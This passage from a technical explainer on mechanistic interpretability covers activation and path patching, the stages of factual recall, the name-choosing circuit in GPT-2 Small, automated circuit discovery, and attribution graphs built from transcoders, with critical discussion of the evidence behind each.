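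Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits at random heads often worked as well as edits at the selected heads, which worked about as well as fine-tuning across all layers. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits were as effective as the full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so the probes may have found something real, but the selected heads weren't the only place where an edit could control what the model writes.

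### Checking a published heatmap

The choice of corrupted prompt affects what patching can find, so a reader should look for more than one. In the task with John and Mary, the clean answer is "Mary", the second name in the prompt. Changing only "John gave" to "Mary gave" makes the answer "John", which comes first in the prompt. Also changing the opening to "When Mary and John" keeps "John" as the answer but puts it second, as in the clean prompt. A head that tracks only the position of the answer can therefore stand out in the heatmap for the first corruption and be missing from the heatmap for the second. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several corruptions for this reason.

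A reader should also ask whether the researchers patched in both directions. A component that matters in only one direction may be redundant or need another component, and patching likely pairs together can show which. The researchers should then test the whole proposed set of components. The set is sufficient on the prompts tested if the model still gives the answer when everything outside the set is corrupted. If the model still gives the answer when the set itself is corrupted, something outside it can also produce that answer.

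Random controls should use as many components as the proposed set, of the same type and at similar depths, with changes of similar size. They should also get the same amount of optimisation. Wang and Veitch's selected heads stood out from random heads under a simple intervention, but not when both received the best available edit.

Finally, researchers should measure an effect on different prompts from those they used to locate it. A grid of 28 layers and 36 tokens has 1,008 cells, so the highest value will partly reflect chance. The risk is greater when researchers also fit a direction to patch. Hindupur and colleagues fitted a direction on 16 examples, and patching it gave the expected answer on all 16 but on only 68.8 per cent of new ones. For their main results, they fitted directions on 128 examples and tested them on 400 others.

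## Where and when does a prediction form?

Causal tracing did not show what MLP blocks write at the subject's last token, or how the answer gets from there to the end of the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied both questions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model completed correctly. One of their prompts was "Beats Music is owned by", for which the correct completion is "Apple".

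### Recalling a single fact

Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues blocked it to find out at which layers the last token receives the information used for the prediction. They set the attention scores between the last position and the subject's positions to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero after the softmax. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

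Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

The researchers applied the logit lens at the last subject token to see what the subject's state contains by then. They measured the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose with depth to almost 50 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL. At layer 40, the state for "Iron Man" gave words such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The researchers also set the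 outputs of either attention or MLP blocks to zero, ten layers at a time, and the results suggested that the early MLP blocks were the main source of these words.

Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three steps:

1. **Subject enrichment:** early MLP blocks add many attributes of the subject to the state at its last token.
2. **Relation transfer:** attention moves information about the relation to the end of the prompt.
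3. **Attribute extraction:** attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the requested attribute and write it at the last token.

They observed this kind of extraction in about 70 per cent of predictions, and the heads' weights often encoded which attribute belongs to which subject. A third possible mechanism for "Paris" is therefore that a head could read "France" and turn it into "Paris" while moving it, so that the MLP blocks at neither position need to look up the capital.

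The word count is only indirect evidence for enrichment, because it measures how many words relate to the subject in general. A state that gives "headphones" and "Dre" for Beats Music would score well without containing "Apple". The account may also not apply to every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that factual associations depend most on early MLP blocks in GPT-style models, but more on attention in Qwen-based models.

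### Several routes to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked more closely at the enrichment step. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For example, the models complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

The first intervention, *lock*, copies the states at Merkel's name after some layer into all later layers at the same positions. Later layers can still read the name, but can't process it any further. The earliest layer at which the states could be locked with the model still answering "German" was 4.6 on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

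Their second intervention, *isolate*, tests which of these early layers the model needs. It processes the name with only a chosen set of layers, feeding the output of each into the next. The skipped layers receive states from a prompt about Bill Gates, so they can supply only "English". The search starts at the embedding and at each step skips as many layers as possible while the model still answers "German". In the researchers' illustration, it jumps from the embedding to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

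| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Facts with a different path when the search may end later | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of these alternative paths | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where they end | 13.93 | 18.06 |

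A typical fact therefore needs several layers, which is evidence against the idea that one layer stores it. The claim that retrieval skips layers fits Qwen much better than Llama, where two thirds of the paths skipped none. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit might succeed at any necessary step, which could explain why editing a fact often works at layers other than those where tracing locates it. This remains a hypothesis because their experiments changed activations, not weights.

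The last state on a path often wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers inserted it into all later layers but corrupted the name in the earlier ones, Llama failed on 44.5 per cent of facts and Qwen on 56 per cent. In those cases, a correct answer also depended on later tokens reading the name partway along the path.

The alternative paths show that the models can retrieve a fact in more than one way, but as the researchers acknowledge, it is unclear whether they do so in ordinary runs. The depth of these paths depends on the intervention. Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 13.9 when the skipped layers received states from the Gates prompt, and at layer 17.7 when they received a copy of the latest state on the path. The length of the paths hardly changed.

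The main paths end early, but this need not conflict with the earlier finding that related words keep accumulating at the subject until much later. Under *lock*, computation at the end of the prompt continues as usual. If the state after layer 5 identifies Merkel clearly enough, later heads or MLP blocks at "is" could still look up the language. The experiment shows when the model can stop processing the name, which may be before "German" appears anywhere in the stream.

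### When the first step finishes too late

The depth at which a model recalls a fact matters more when it needs that fact to recall another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. Suppose only layers 5 to 12 can look up spouses, and the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 15. No remaining layer can then look up his spouse, even though the model's weights store both facts.

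In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in six Llama and Pythia models. They left out questions that a model could still answer with a part missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They then used Patchscopes to find the first layer where they could decode Lennon at "Imagine" and the first where they could decode Ono at the end of the prompt.

On questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate person or thing first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. On questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts, those averages were 11.9 and 17.2. The pattern was weaker in the other models. The intermediate appeared later on failed questions in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. These averages also leave out many questions, because Patchscopes found the intermediate at that position in only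 41 to 78 per cent of cases.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Biran and colleagues took a state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue from there. This *back-patching* runs the state through the layers in between a second time. For up to 66 per cent of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model offers 496 such choices at each position, so a single fixed choice might repair fewer questions. But the result suggests that the required knowledge was often in layers that had run before the model could use it.

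### The handoff between positions

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) present a viewer for reading and editing every state in a grid of layers and tokens. They used it to study prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere.

At the city's name in the US questions, the Jacobian lens ranked the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. At the last token, the state appeared before the capital in 92 per cent of cases, with the state at a median of layer 23 and the capital at 27. In 77 per cent of questions about other countries, by contrast, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier, as it would if the model had memorised which capital goes with which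 city.

The researchers also asked the model the same question about Oakland and copied one state at a time from that run into the Dallas run. Copying the state at the city's name changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. Copying the state at the last token had no effect until layer 25, when it began to change the answer. Zahedi and colleagues call this change the handoff. The handoff comes at a different depth on other tasks. In prompts that ask directly for a country's capital, replacing "Russia" with "Japan" worked up to layer 21.

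"Texas" is readable on both sides of the handoff, at the city token and at the last token, but editing it has different effects at each. Using the Jacobian lens's directions to exchange one state's name for another's at the city token made the model give the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 trials. The same exchange at the last token worked in at most 8 per cent. On the Dallas question, the last-token exchange made the model answer "California" instead of the state's capital, "Sacramento".

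Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city token. The results fit this conclusion, but the failed exchange at the last token is weaker evidence for it than the successful one. In another of their experiments, pushing the last token's state along a Jacobian-lens direction rarely determined the model's output before the top layers. The exchange may therefore have failed because these directions are a poor way to edit the last token's state, even if the model uses the information there.

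### Answers before the written reasoning

A prediction can also form several tokens before the model writes it. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma 400 questions, told it to think step by step, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They checked whether either lens ranked the final answer first anywhere in the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

| Type of question | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
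|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% |
| Two facts | 39% | 43% |
| Deduction or tracking changes | 53% | 63% |
| Putting objects in order | 7% | 5% |

For the first three types, a plausible wrong answer came first at most 5 per cent of the time. For ordering puzzles it came first more often than the right one, so the model seems to need its written steps there. The researchers didn't edit any of these early answers, so the model might still reach its final answer through the reasoning even when it has an early one available.

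Sometimes whether a model answers correctly depends on which token it samples. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, drew 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were false. The states before the first sampled token were identical, so the prompt alone did not determine whether the answer would be right.

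Akarlar then patched states between runs that gave right answers and runs that gave false ones. At the best layer for each direction, patching a state from a false run into a right one made the answer false in 87.5 per cent of 24 trials, while the reverse patch made a false answer right in 33.3 per cent. Akarlar takes this as a sign that false answers are more stable. But only 10.4 per cent of fresh samples on these prompts were right without any patch, which may explain part of the difference.

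### A calculation in three steps

A clearer example of steps in order comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude Opus 4.5 received the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires

4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49

The paper rescales layer numbers to run from 0 to 100. In the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens showed none of the three results, 21, 42 and 49. All three then rose together in the lens's ranking until around layer 71, where 21 reached the top. The number 42 reached the top about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

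To test this order, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one result at a time. For the first sum, they averaged the model's states over many prompts in which the sum was some other number v, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer:

new h = h + average(sum = v) − average(sum = 21)

With v = 30, for example, the answer should become 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. Replacing 42 with 50 should give 57, and replacing 49 should give the new number. The researchers compared the logit of the implied answer with the logit of 49.

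Replacing 21 at around layer 71 changed the answer, but replacing it much earlier or later had no effect. Replacing 42 worked at around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Each replacement worked at about the depth where the original number first ranked highest in the lens output. Replacing 21 late presumably fails because the model has already used it in the multiplication. Replacing it early may fail because the states don't yet vary with the sum, so there is almost nothing to add.

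A separate test on Sonnet 4.5 shows that later layers treat 21 and 42 as different steps in the calculation. Swapping 42 for 63 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), while swapping 21 for 63 made it favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If the lens vector for 63 merely pushed the model toward a fixed output, both swaps should have given the same answer.

Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the lens doesn't show how the model does the first addition. All this evidence comes from a single calculation, though varying the replacement numbers makes a coincidence unlikely.

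### Does depth divide into stages?

The first logit-lens results on GPT-2 fit the idea that a model forms a rough prediction early and then refines it, and so do Csordás and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3.1 70B.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, divide this process into three phases. They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they found the directions in the hidden state that the lens's matrix changes most, then measured how similar these directions were from one layer to the next. The similarity rose, stayed roughly level, and fell:

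- **Seeding Multiplexing** took up about 20 per cent of the layers. The tuned lens's top token was already the model's final choice at 20 to 35 per cent of positions, while the logit lens matched it at about 1 per cent.
- **Hoisting Overriding** took up about 59 per cent. The tuned lens's match rate rose to about 56 per cent, but the logit lens reached only 3 to 10 per cent.
- **Focal Convergence** took up the last 21 per cent. Writes became much larger, and the logit lens's match rate rose to between 30 and 50 per cent.

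Deeper models had a longer middle phase, while the early and late phases kept roughly the same number of layers. Lombardo and colleagues infer that early layers set up candidates, middle layers select one, and the last layers turn the selection into a form the unembedding can use. They ran no interventions to test this.

Early matches between a lens's output and the model's final prediction are the least convincing evidence of when a prediction forms. Many tokens are easy to predict from the previous token, so a lens can match the final prediction at layer 1, before the model has compared any candidates. A tuned lens can also do computation that the model does in a later layer.

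Late layers can produce new results, not just refine an existing answer, when a prompt requires several steps. In the calculation, 42 and 49 ranked first in the lens only in the last quarter of the network. A write that is small compared with the stream can still change which of two close candidates ranks first, and an average over ordinary text can hide the prompts that need more computation.

Gurnee and colleagues found a different division in Sonnet 4.5. They call layers up to about 38 "sensory", because the Jacobian lens shows little there that makes sense. Layers from about 38 to 92 are the "workspace", where the lens shows concepts that often persist over several tokens. In the remaining "motor" layers, the lens mostly shows the next token. The lens's vectors also form three groups when compared across layers, though some models change more gradually. Testing only 25 layers makes the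 boundaries look sharper than they are.

These boundaries might reflect where the lens works and not what the model does. The researchers therefore tested the first one without the lens. They used sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

mixed embedding = (1 − α) · e(B) + α · e(A)

At each layer, they measured how far the resulting state had moved from the state for pure B to the state for pure A:

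share = (h(α) − h(B)) · (h(A) − h(B)) / |h(A) − h(B)|²

The share ranges from 0 (B) to 1 (A). Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, the share in early layers was roughly proportional to α. From around layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at some value of α. Even when the mixture was most ambiguous on average, states in the middle layers mostly settled on one country or the other for each sentence.

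This is evidence that the model changes how it represents its input near the lower boundary. But the jump sharpened over roughly layers 21 to 42, so the change is more gradual than a single boundary suggests. The jump also concerns which country appears in the input, and the model may identify that country long before it predicts anything about it.

Lombardo and colleagues' division has boundaries at about 20 and 79 per cent of depth, compared with 38 and 92 for the division in Sonnet 4.5. The models differ, and so do the measurements. One measurement follows the directions that best predict the next token and the other follows the concepts a model could put into words, so there is little reason to expect both to change at the same layer.

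### One prompt, four layers

Even for a single prompt, "the layer where the answer appears" can mean several things. It may be the first layer where a lens can decode the answer, or the first where patching a state is sufficient to change it. It may also be the last layer where the model still needs the state at some earlier position, or the layer after which the lens's top word no longer changes. The Dallas prompt gives a different layer for each:

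| Meaning | Test in Gemma-3-4B-it | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Last necessary | Replacing the state at "Dallas" still changes the answer | 24 |
| First sufficient | Copying the state at "is" from the Oakland run starts to change the answer | 25 |
| First decodable | "Austin" enters the Jacobian lens's top five at "is" | 26 |
| No longer changing | "Austin" becomes the lens's top word at "is" and stays there | 31 |

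The first two rows concern different positions. The state at "is" remains necessary up to the unembedding, so looking for the last necessary layer makes sense only for an earlier token. The handoff occurs between these two rows.

Patching can change the answer one layer before the lens shows it, because a state can determine an answer without containing it. At layer 25, the lens still ranks "Texas" first at the word "is". The state only needs to contain information that later layers can turn into "Austin". In other cases a lens could show the answer first, for example if the lens performs the lookup itself or if the model holds a copy of the answer that it doesn't use.

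The last two rows also depend on the researcher's threshold. "Austin" is among the lens's top five words for five layers before it ranks first, and in most of those layers the top word is "Dallas". If only the top word counted, the answer would first be decodable at layer 31. With a threshold looser than the top five, it could be decodable before layer 26.

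## How is a computation traced from part to part?

The tests on the Dallas prompt found layers and positions that matter for the answer "Austin", but they didn't show which component sends what to which other component.

Suppose a network has two layers, each of which adds its output to a running total that starts at x. In one version, the first layer outputs 2x and the second outputs a copy of the running total, so with x = 1 the total goes from 1 to 3 to 6. In another version, the first layer outputs 4x and the second outputs a copy of the original x, so the total goes from 1 to 5 to 6. Replacing only the first layer's input with 0 lowers the final total from 6 to 2 in both versions, even though the second layer uses the first layer's output only in the first version.

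Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, separate such cases by giving each path through the network its own copy of the input:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

f₀ and f₁ are the two layers. Setting only x₃ to 0 tests the path through both layers. The output falls to 4 in the version where the second layer reads what the first layer wrote, and stays at 6 in the other version. A description of a circuit must therefore include the connections between parts, or edges, as well as a list of the parts.

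### Patching a single path

Path patching first appeared in Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, as a way to measure how one attention head affects another. For a sending head and a later receiving head, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the altered run. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLP blocks recompute, and record what arrives at the receiver.
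3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Let everything after the receiver compute as usual.
4. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Since the other heads' outputs can't change in step 2, the change reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and any MLP blocks in between. The researcher can also restrict the replacement to the receiver's query, key or value to see whether the sender affects where the receiver attends or what it copies. To build a circuit, the researcher starts with the logits as the receiver, finds the heads that matter, and then makes those heads the receivers.

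### How GPT-2 Small chooses a name

Wang and colleagues used this method to explain how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and it gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on 99.3 per cent of such prompts. The altered prompts kept the same grammar but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

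The researchers patched the direct paths to the logits and found that three heads in layers 9 and 10 did the most to raise "Mary" over "John". These *name movers* attend mainly to "Mary", and they seem to copy whichever name they attend to. When the researchers passed a name's state through one of these heads as if the head attended only to that name, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The choice between the names must therefore depend on where these heads attend.

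Wang and colleagues next patched paths into the name movers' queries and found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered. They call these *S-inhibition heads*, after the subject of the sentence. The heads read mainly from the second "John", and patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They send the name movers both the name and the position to avoid, and the position has the larger effect.

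The S-inhibition heads don't look at the first "John" themselves, so they must get its position from somewhere else. Patching their values led to heads that work at the second "John". This table gives the whole circuit, roughly in the order in which the heads act:

| Heads | Where they work | What they read | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | "The token before this was John" |
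| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Position of the first "John" |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | Last token | Second "John" | Name and position to avoid |
| Name mover | Last token | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Last token | "Mary" | The opposite of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Last token | Varies | "Mary", mostly when name movers are missing |

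The model predicts "Mary" by reducing attention to "John". Nanda's patching grid for the same task did not show what information moves from the second "John" to the end of the prompt. Much of it is a pointer to the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs that pointed to a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. It fell by less than 8 per cent as much when they changed the names but kept the positions.

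The researchers found the backup heads when they ablated all the name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, an early example of self-repair. The circuit has 26 heads, including the backups, and it kept 87 per cent of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced all attention heads outside it with averages. They left the MLP blocks in place, and the model couldn't do the task without those after the first layer. The circuit therefore explains how attention routes the names but little of what the MLP blocks contribute.

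If the model finds the correct answer, "Mary", by avoiding repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary's day made GPT-2 rate "John" as more likely than "Mary" on 23 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4 per cent.

A diagram may include the right heads and still leave out most of the paths that matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction, in which a model that has read "Nathan" completes a later "N" with "athan". In this account, a previous-token head marks "athan" as following "N", and an induction head uses that mark to find "athan" and copy it. The researchers took a two-layer model without MLP blocks and fed unrelated text into every path to its two induction heads that the account treats as unimportant. The remaining paths explained only 28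 per cent of the heads' effect on the loss. This rose to 49 per cent when first-layer heads could also pass on information about the tokens at which the account expects the induction heads to read. These results show that the induction heads used more inputs than the simple account allowed for.

### Searching for edges automatically

Tracing a circuit this way takes a lot of work for each task. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automates the patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how ACDC treats the model as a graph of heads and MLP blocks and works back from the output. At each edge, it replaces what the sender passes to the receiver with the value from a corrupted run. If the output distribution changes by less than a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge. The remaining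 edges are the proposed circuit.

ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand, but it has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Edge attribution patching, from Syed and colleagues, instead estimates the effect of every edge at once, using the gradient as attribution patching does. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, so the estimate is still unreliable when the effect is far from linear. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a successor by Hanna and colleagues that integrates the gradient over the change instead of using its value at one end. This successor needs more passes through the model but gives more faithful circuits.

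Another problem is that existing searches treat a circuit as the same at every token position, as Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. In the sentence about Mary and John, position is part of the explanation, but an edge between an induction head and an S-inhibition head doesn't show that the information travels from the second "John" to the last token.

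### Replacing MLP blocks with readable parts

An edge between two whole blocks is not very informative if each block does many unrelated things. The features of a sparse autoencoder are smaller units, but they describe a state, not the computation that produced it. A transcoder is trained to imitate the computation of an MLP block by predicting the block's output from its input, using only a few active features.

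Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. With x(l) for the stream that layer l reads, the feature activations and the imitated MLP output are

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = sum over layers k ≤ l of W_dec(k→l) · a(k)

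JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training penalises both the error in ŷ and the amount of feature activity.

Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. The largest one built for an 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, produced the same top token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, which makes it a poor substitute. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so easy tokens don't inflate the figure.

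The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they study. They add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, and they freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly, but only because it was built to, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

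Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers at once, which makes the explanation shorter. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. But the shorter explanation can hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. If the model does go back and forth between the city and the country, the shorter explanation misrepresents that process.

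### An attribution graph

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation. To get w, one follows everything the source writes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and measures how much of it lies along the direction that the target reads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. For example, a "Texas" feature might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 from a "state" feature and −0.3 from a correction. Its input is 2.5, so it is active at 2.5 if its threshold is lower than that.

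The resulting attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the likeliest output tokens. The corrections appear as *error nodes*, which affect other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node to sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths to the output:

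influence = A + A² + A³ + …

Suppose the "Austin" output gets 0.4 of its input from "Texas" and 0.6 from "say Austin", which gets 0.5 of its own input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" on the output is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Discarding the least influential nodes typically removes nine tenths of the total and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand, so the result can depend on their judgement.

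A graph describes the replacement model, so it needs to be checked against the original model. Researchers usually do this by suppressing or amplifying a group of features in the original and seeing whether downstream groups change as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues found that a graph's influence scores ranked the effects of ablating one feature on another fairly well (a correlation of 0.72). They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over more layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than single steps.

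### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have completed it using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by identifying the state first.

The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features, and to a lesser extent "state" features, activate "Texas" features. In parallel, "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. Together, the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups make "Austin" more likely, partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features. A direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" looks like the memorised shortcut.

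Suppressing "Dallas" in the original model also suppressed "Texas" and "say Austin", but left "say a capital" largely intact. The model then gave other state capitals, with Albany at 34 per cent and Sacramento at 33. Suppressing "say a capital" instead produced completions that weren't capitals. This is consistent with the model finding the state and the request for a capital separately and then combining them.

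The researchers also suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on features taken from similar prompts about other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
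| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

All five answers fit the new place, so whatever reads "Texas" can produce answers other than "Austin". The results for US states are the most convincing, because those swaps needed less strength. At eight times the normal strength, features for China might push the model towards "Beijing" by a route it wouldn't otherwise use. The swaps also don't show how much of the original answer came through the shortcut.

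*ADAG* (2026), which describes such graphs automatically, found a similar structure in the open model Llama 3.1 8B on a question about Dallas, and steered each group of features in the graph. Steering the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4 per cent. Steering the "Dallas Texas" group left "Austin" at 52.7 per cent, with "Oklahoma" next at 22.1 per cent. Steering many of the other groups hardly changed the answer, even when their labels were plausible, such as "western state capitals", so a group's presence in the graph is weak evidence that it affects the answer.

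The Dallas graph is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. Error nodes sometimes hide the important steps. For a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why Haiku refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

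Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, and several groups have since reproduced many of the findings. A joint review of that work, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares an attribution graph to the trace of a single run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but finding out how it adds any two numbers requires comparing many prompts.

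### Explaining where attention goes

Because a graph holds attention patterns fixed, it shows what a head moved but not why the head attended to that position, which can be the most important part of the computation. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph traced this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model attended to it.

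Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. A head's attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the state at the query position and the state at the key position. If both states are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = sum over i, j of a(i) · b(j) · (f(i)ᵀ W f(j)) + terms for biases and errors

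Here a(i) and b(j) are the strengths of features f(i) at the query and f(j) at the key, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. In the example, the relevant heads attended partly to names in general and partly to names of an aunt or uncle. Removing the "name of aunt/uncle" feature at "Sally" only from these heads' keys made Haiku predict common names for aunts instead.

Another example was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The old graph showed only that the model answered "B" because it attended to "B". The new graph showed attention heads attending to "correct answer" features on the option 1945. Moving those features to another option changed the model's answer.

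The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. But the edges through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, and may be accurate only very close to the prompt studied. Explaining an attention score also doesn't fully explain the attention weight, which depends on the scores of all the other positions.

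### Neurons instead of transcoders

A researcher can also build the graph from the model's own MLP neurons. Their contributions add up exactly to the block's output, so this method requires no transcoder and introduces no reconstruction error. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons above an activation threshold on every measure they used, including how easy the units were to interpret.

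Better automatic labelling may make neurons more practical by reducing the work of reading large graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has language models label and group a graph's units. The procedure works for both neurons and transcoder features, and the paper makes a first comparison of the two on prompts about capitals. However, it ignores each unit's layer and position and the edges between units, all of which people use when they group features by hand. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends attribution graphs to images in Gemma-3-4B, human experts still derived the final circuits.

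*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also gets a smaller graph, by tracing only the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason. The features in its graphs represent what has changed, and everything the base model already did becomes part of the edges. This suits questions about the effects of training, but a step carried over from the base model won't appear as a node.

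### Models trained to be traceable

All these methods are meant to explain models that nobody designed to be explained. One alternative is to train a model with few connections. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse and attention-sparse training as examples. When most weights are zero, each unit has few neighbours to trace, but the model loses capacity.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, keeps the connections and changes the units. An ordinary MLP neuron can take any of a wide range of values. Oskin's units instead combine two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

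A and B = A · B

A and not B = A · (1 − B)

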